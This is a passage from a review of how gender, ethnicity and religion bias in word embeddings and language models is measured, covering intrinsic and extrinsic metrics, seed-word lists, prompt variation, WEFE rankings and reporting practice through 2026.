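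The same method works for more than two groups and for both text and embeddings. Bommasani and Liang compared their embedding metric with American employment statistics for 104 professions and found significant correlations in every setting. Some older metrics correlated negatively or not at all. They traced one failure to a 2019 formula that adds a word's similarity to "man" and its similarity to "woman" instead of subtracting one from the other. If "scientist" has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with both words, the sum is 1.0 even though the difference is zero.

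They also applied their metric to eight debiasing methods. Every method reduced bias on the metric its inventors had targeted, but seven increased it on the new one. This is strong evidence that debiasing results depend on the metric. It is weaker evidence that the new metric is the right one, because employment statistics can confirm that an embedding reflects society but not that an application using it will treat people unfairly.

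Bommasani and Liang couldn't test their metric's convergent validity in the usual way because no earlier metric was trusted enough to serve as a standard. They acknowledge that further tests would probably reveal weaknesses. They deliberately give no procedure for minimising their score because they doubt that minimising it would make language technology less harmful.

### Proposed remedies and their costs

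Orgad and Belinkov recommend measuring bias in the application itself because a performance gap between groups shows who is harmed and how. This takes extra work, since someone has to build a system and label test data. Lum and colleagues' work with realistic tasks suggests that the result may also apply only to that use, in which case the developer of a general chat model would have to test each use separately.

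Intrinsic metrics can be more useful when matched to the task. Katô and Miyao's WEAT scores predicted coreference gaps well when they used occupations from the test set. This could save someone with 50 embeddings a lot of work, because they could build an application with only the few that score best. But the approach requires knowing the task in advance, worked poorly for hate speech, and can't reveal bias from the task's own training data.

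**Results are easier to compare when papers share a metric or a dataset.** Benchmarks usually combine the two, but Orgad and Belinkov show that researchers can separate them. For example, WinoBias was designed to measure performance gaps in coreference, but researchers can also use it to test which version of a sentence a language model assigns a higher probability. If one paper uses dataset 1 with metric 1 and another uses dataset 2 with metric 2, a reader can't tell whether the dataset or the metric caused a difference in their results. Keeping one of them constant solves this but takes more work, because three datasets and nine metrics give 27 scores per model. Agreeing on one metric can also entrench a bad one.

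When Antoniak and Mimno collected lists of seed words from 18 papers, they found some hidden in computer code and contradictory versions from the same project. For one paper, they couldn't find the full list at all. They recommend publishing every list with its origin and the reason for choosing it, and comparing it with alternatives. Publishing a list takes very little effort and lets other people notice problems, such as "mom" being on the list for domestic work, though it doesn't fix them.

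Researchers should report results for many prompts, as a range or a full table, to show the shifts and interactions that an average hides. Spreading a fixed number of questions over random templates, as Gan and colleagues did, gives a good average without adding questions, but measuring how each model does with each wording takes more. Researchers should also choose the prompts before seeing the scores. Zayed and colleagues' search for prompts that made bias tests agree shows how easily a later choice can produce the desired result.

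Researchers can combine rankings from many tests. *WEFE* (Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and Pérez, 2020) presents software that does this for word embeddings. The software runs each metric on many sets of word lists, averages the sizes of the scores and ranks the embeddings. Using ranks lets researchers compare metrics that have different units. Badilla and colleagues ranked seven embeddings with four metrics: the WEAT test statistic, the WEAT effect size, RNSB and a metric based on distances between vectors. The table gives Spearman's coefficients for the six pairs of metrics, calculated from the published ranks.

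| Bias | Word-list tests | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 7 | 0.68 | 0.43 to 0.89 |
| Ethnicity | 9 | 0.46 | 0.14 to 0.89 |
| Religion | 9 | 0.27 | −0.25 to 0.57 |

The metrics agree fairly well on gender and poorly on religion, although seven embeddings is a small sample for estimating a correlation. The agreement on gender may come partly from including an embedding debiased for gender, which ranked first on three of the four metrics.

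A single overall ranking can also hide differences that matter to a user. By the WEAT test statistic, the gender-debiased embedding ranks first overall but sixth out of seven for religion. Ranks also hide how far apart the scores are. For ethnicity, the top two embeddings have almost identical WEAT scores, 0.46 and 0.47, while the bottom two have 0.75 and 1.00. The result still depends on the word lists, which Badilla and colleagues acknowledge are a subjective choice. They suggested a standard set, which would make papers easier to compare, but any bias the set didn't cover would go unmeasured in all of them.

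These remedies partly conflict. A standard test lets readers compare a model with others, while a test designed for one application is more useful for deciding whether to use the model there. A paper could reasonably report both, running a widely used test with its original settings and a second test designed for the intended use.

### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

In 2021, Du and colleagues called for reliability tests of extrinsic metrics, and researchers have since run some. Gan and colleagues repeated identical prompts to separate the effect of rewording from chance, and Gringras estimated a generalizability coefficient. Gringras also registered the design of his main study before running it, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. This matters because scoring refusals with a simple keyword classifier would have created, reversed or exaggerated an effect in four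 of five exploratory findings. He used Claude Opus 4.6 to build much of the testing software and also tested that model, so he asks for an independent team to repeat the study with software built using a different model.

The HELM benchmark had used Bommasani and Liang's metrics to evaluate more than 30 language models by the time their paper appeared.

It is less clear whether ordinary papers have changed. Orgad and Belinkov's survey of the metrics in use dates from 2022. Most of the newer studies that compare several wordings are about measurement itself, so they are a poor guide to what other researchers do. Even *BanglaBBQ*, which tried three wordings in 2026, based its main results on one of them. *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* still relied on only 120 sentence pairs in 2025.
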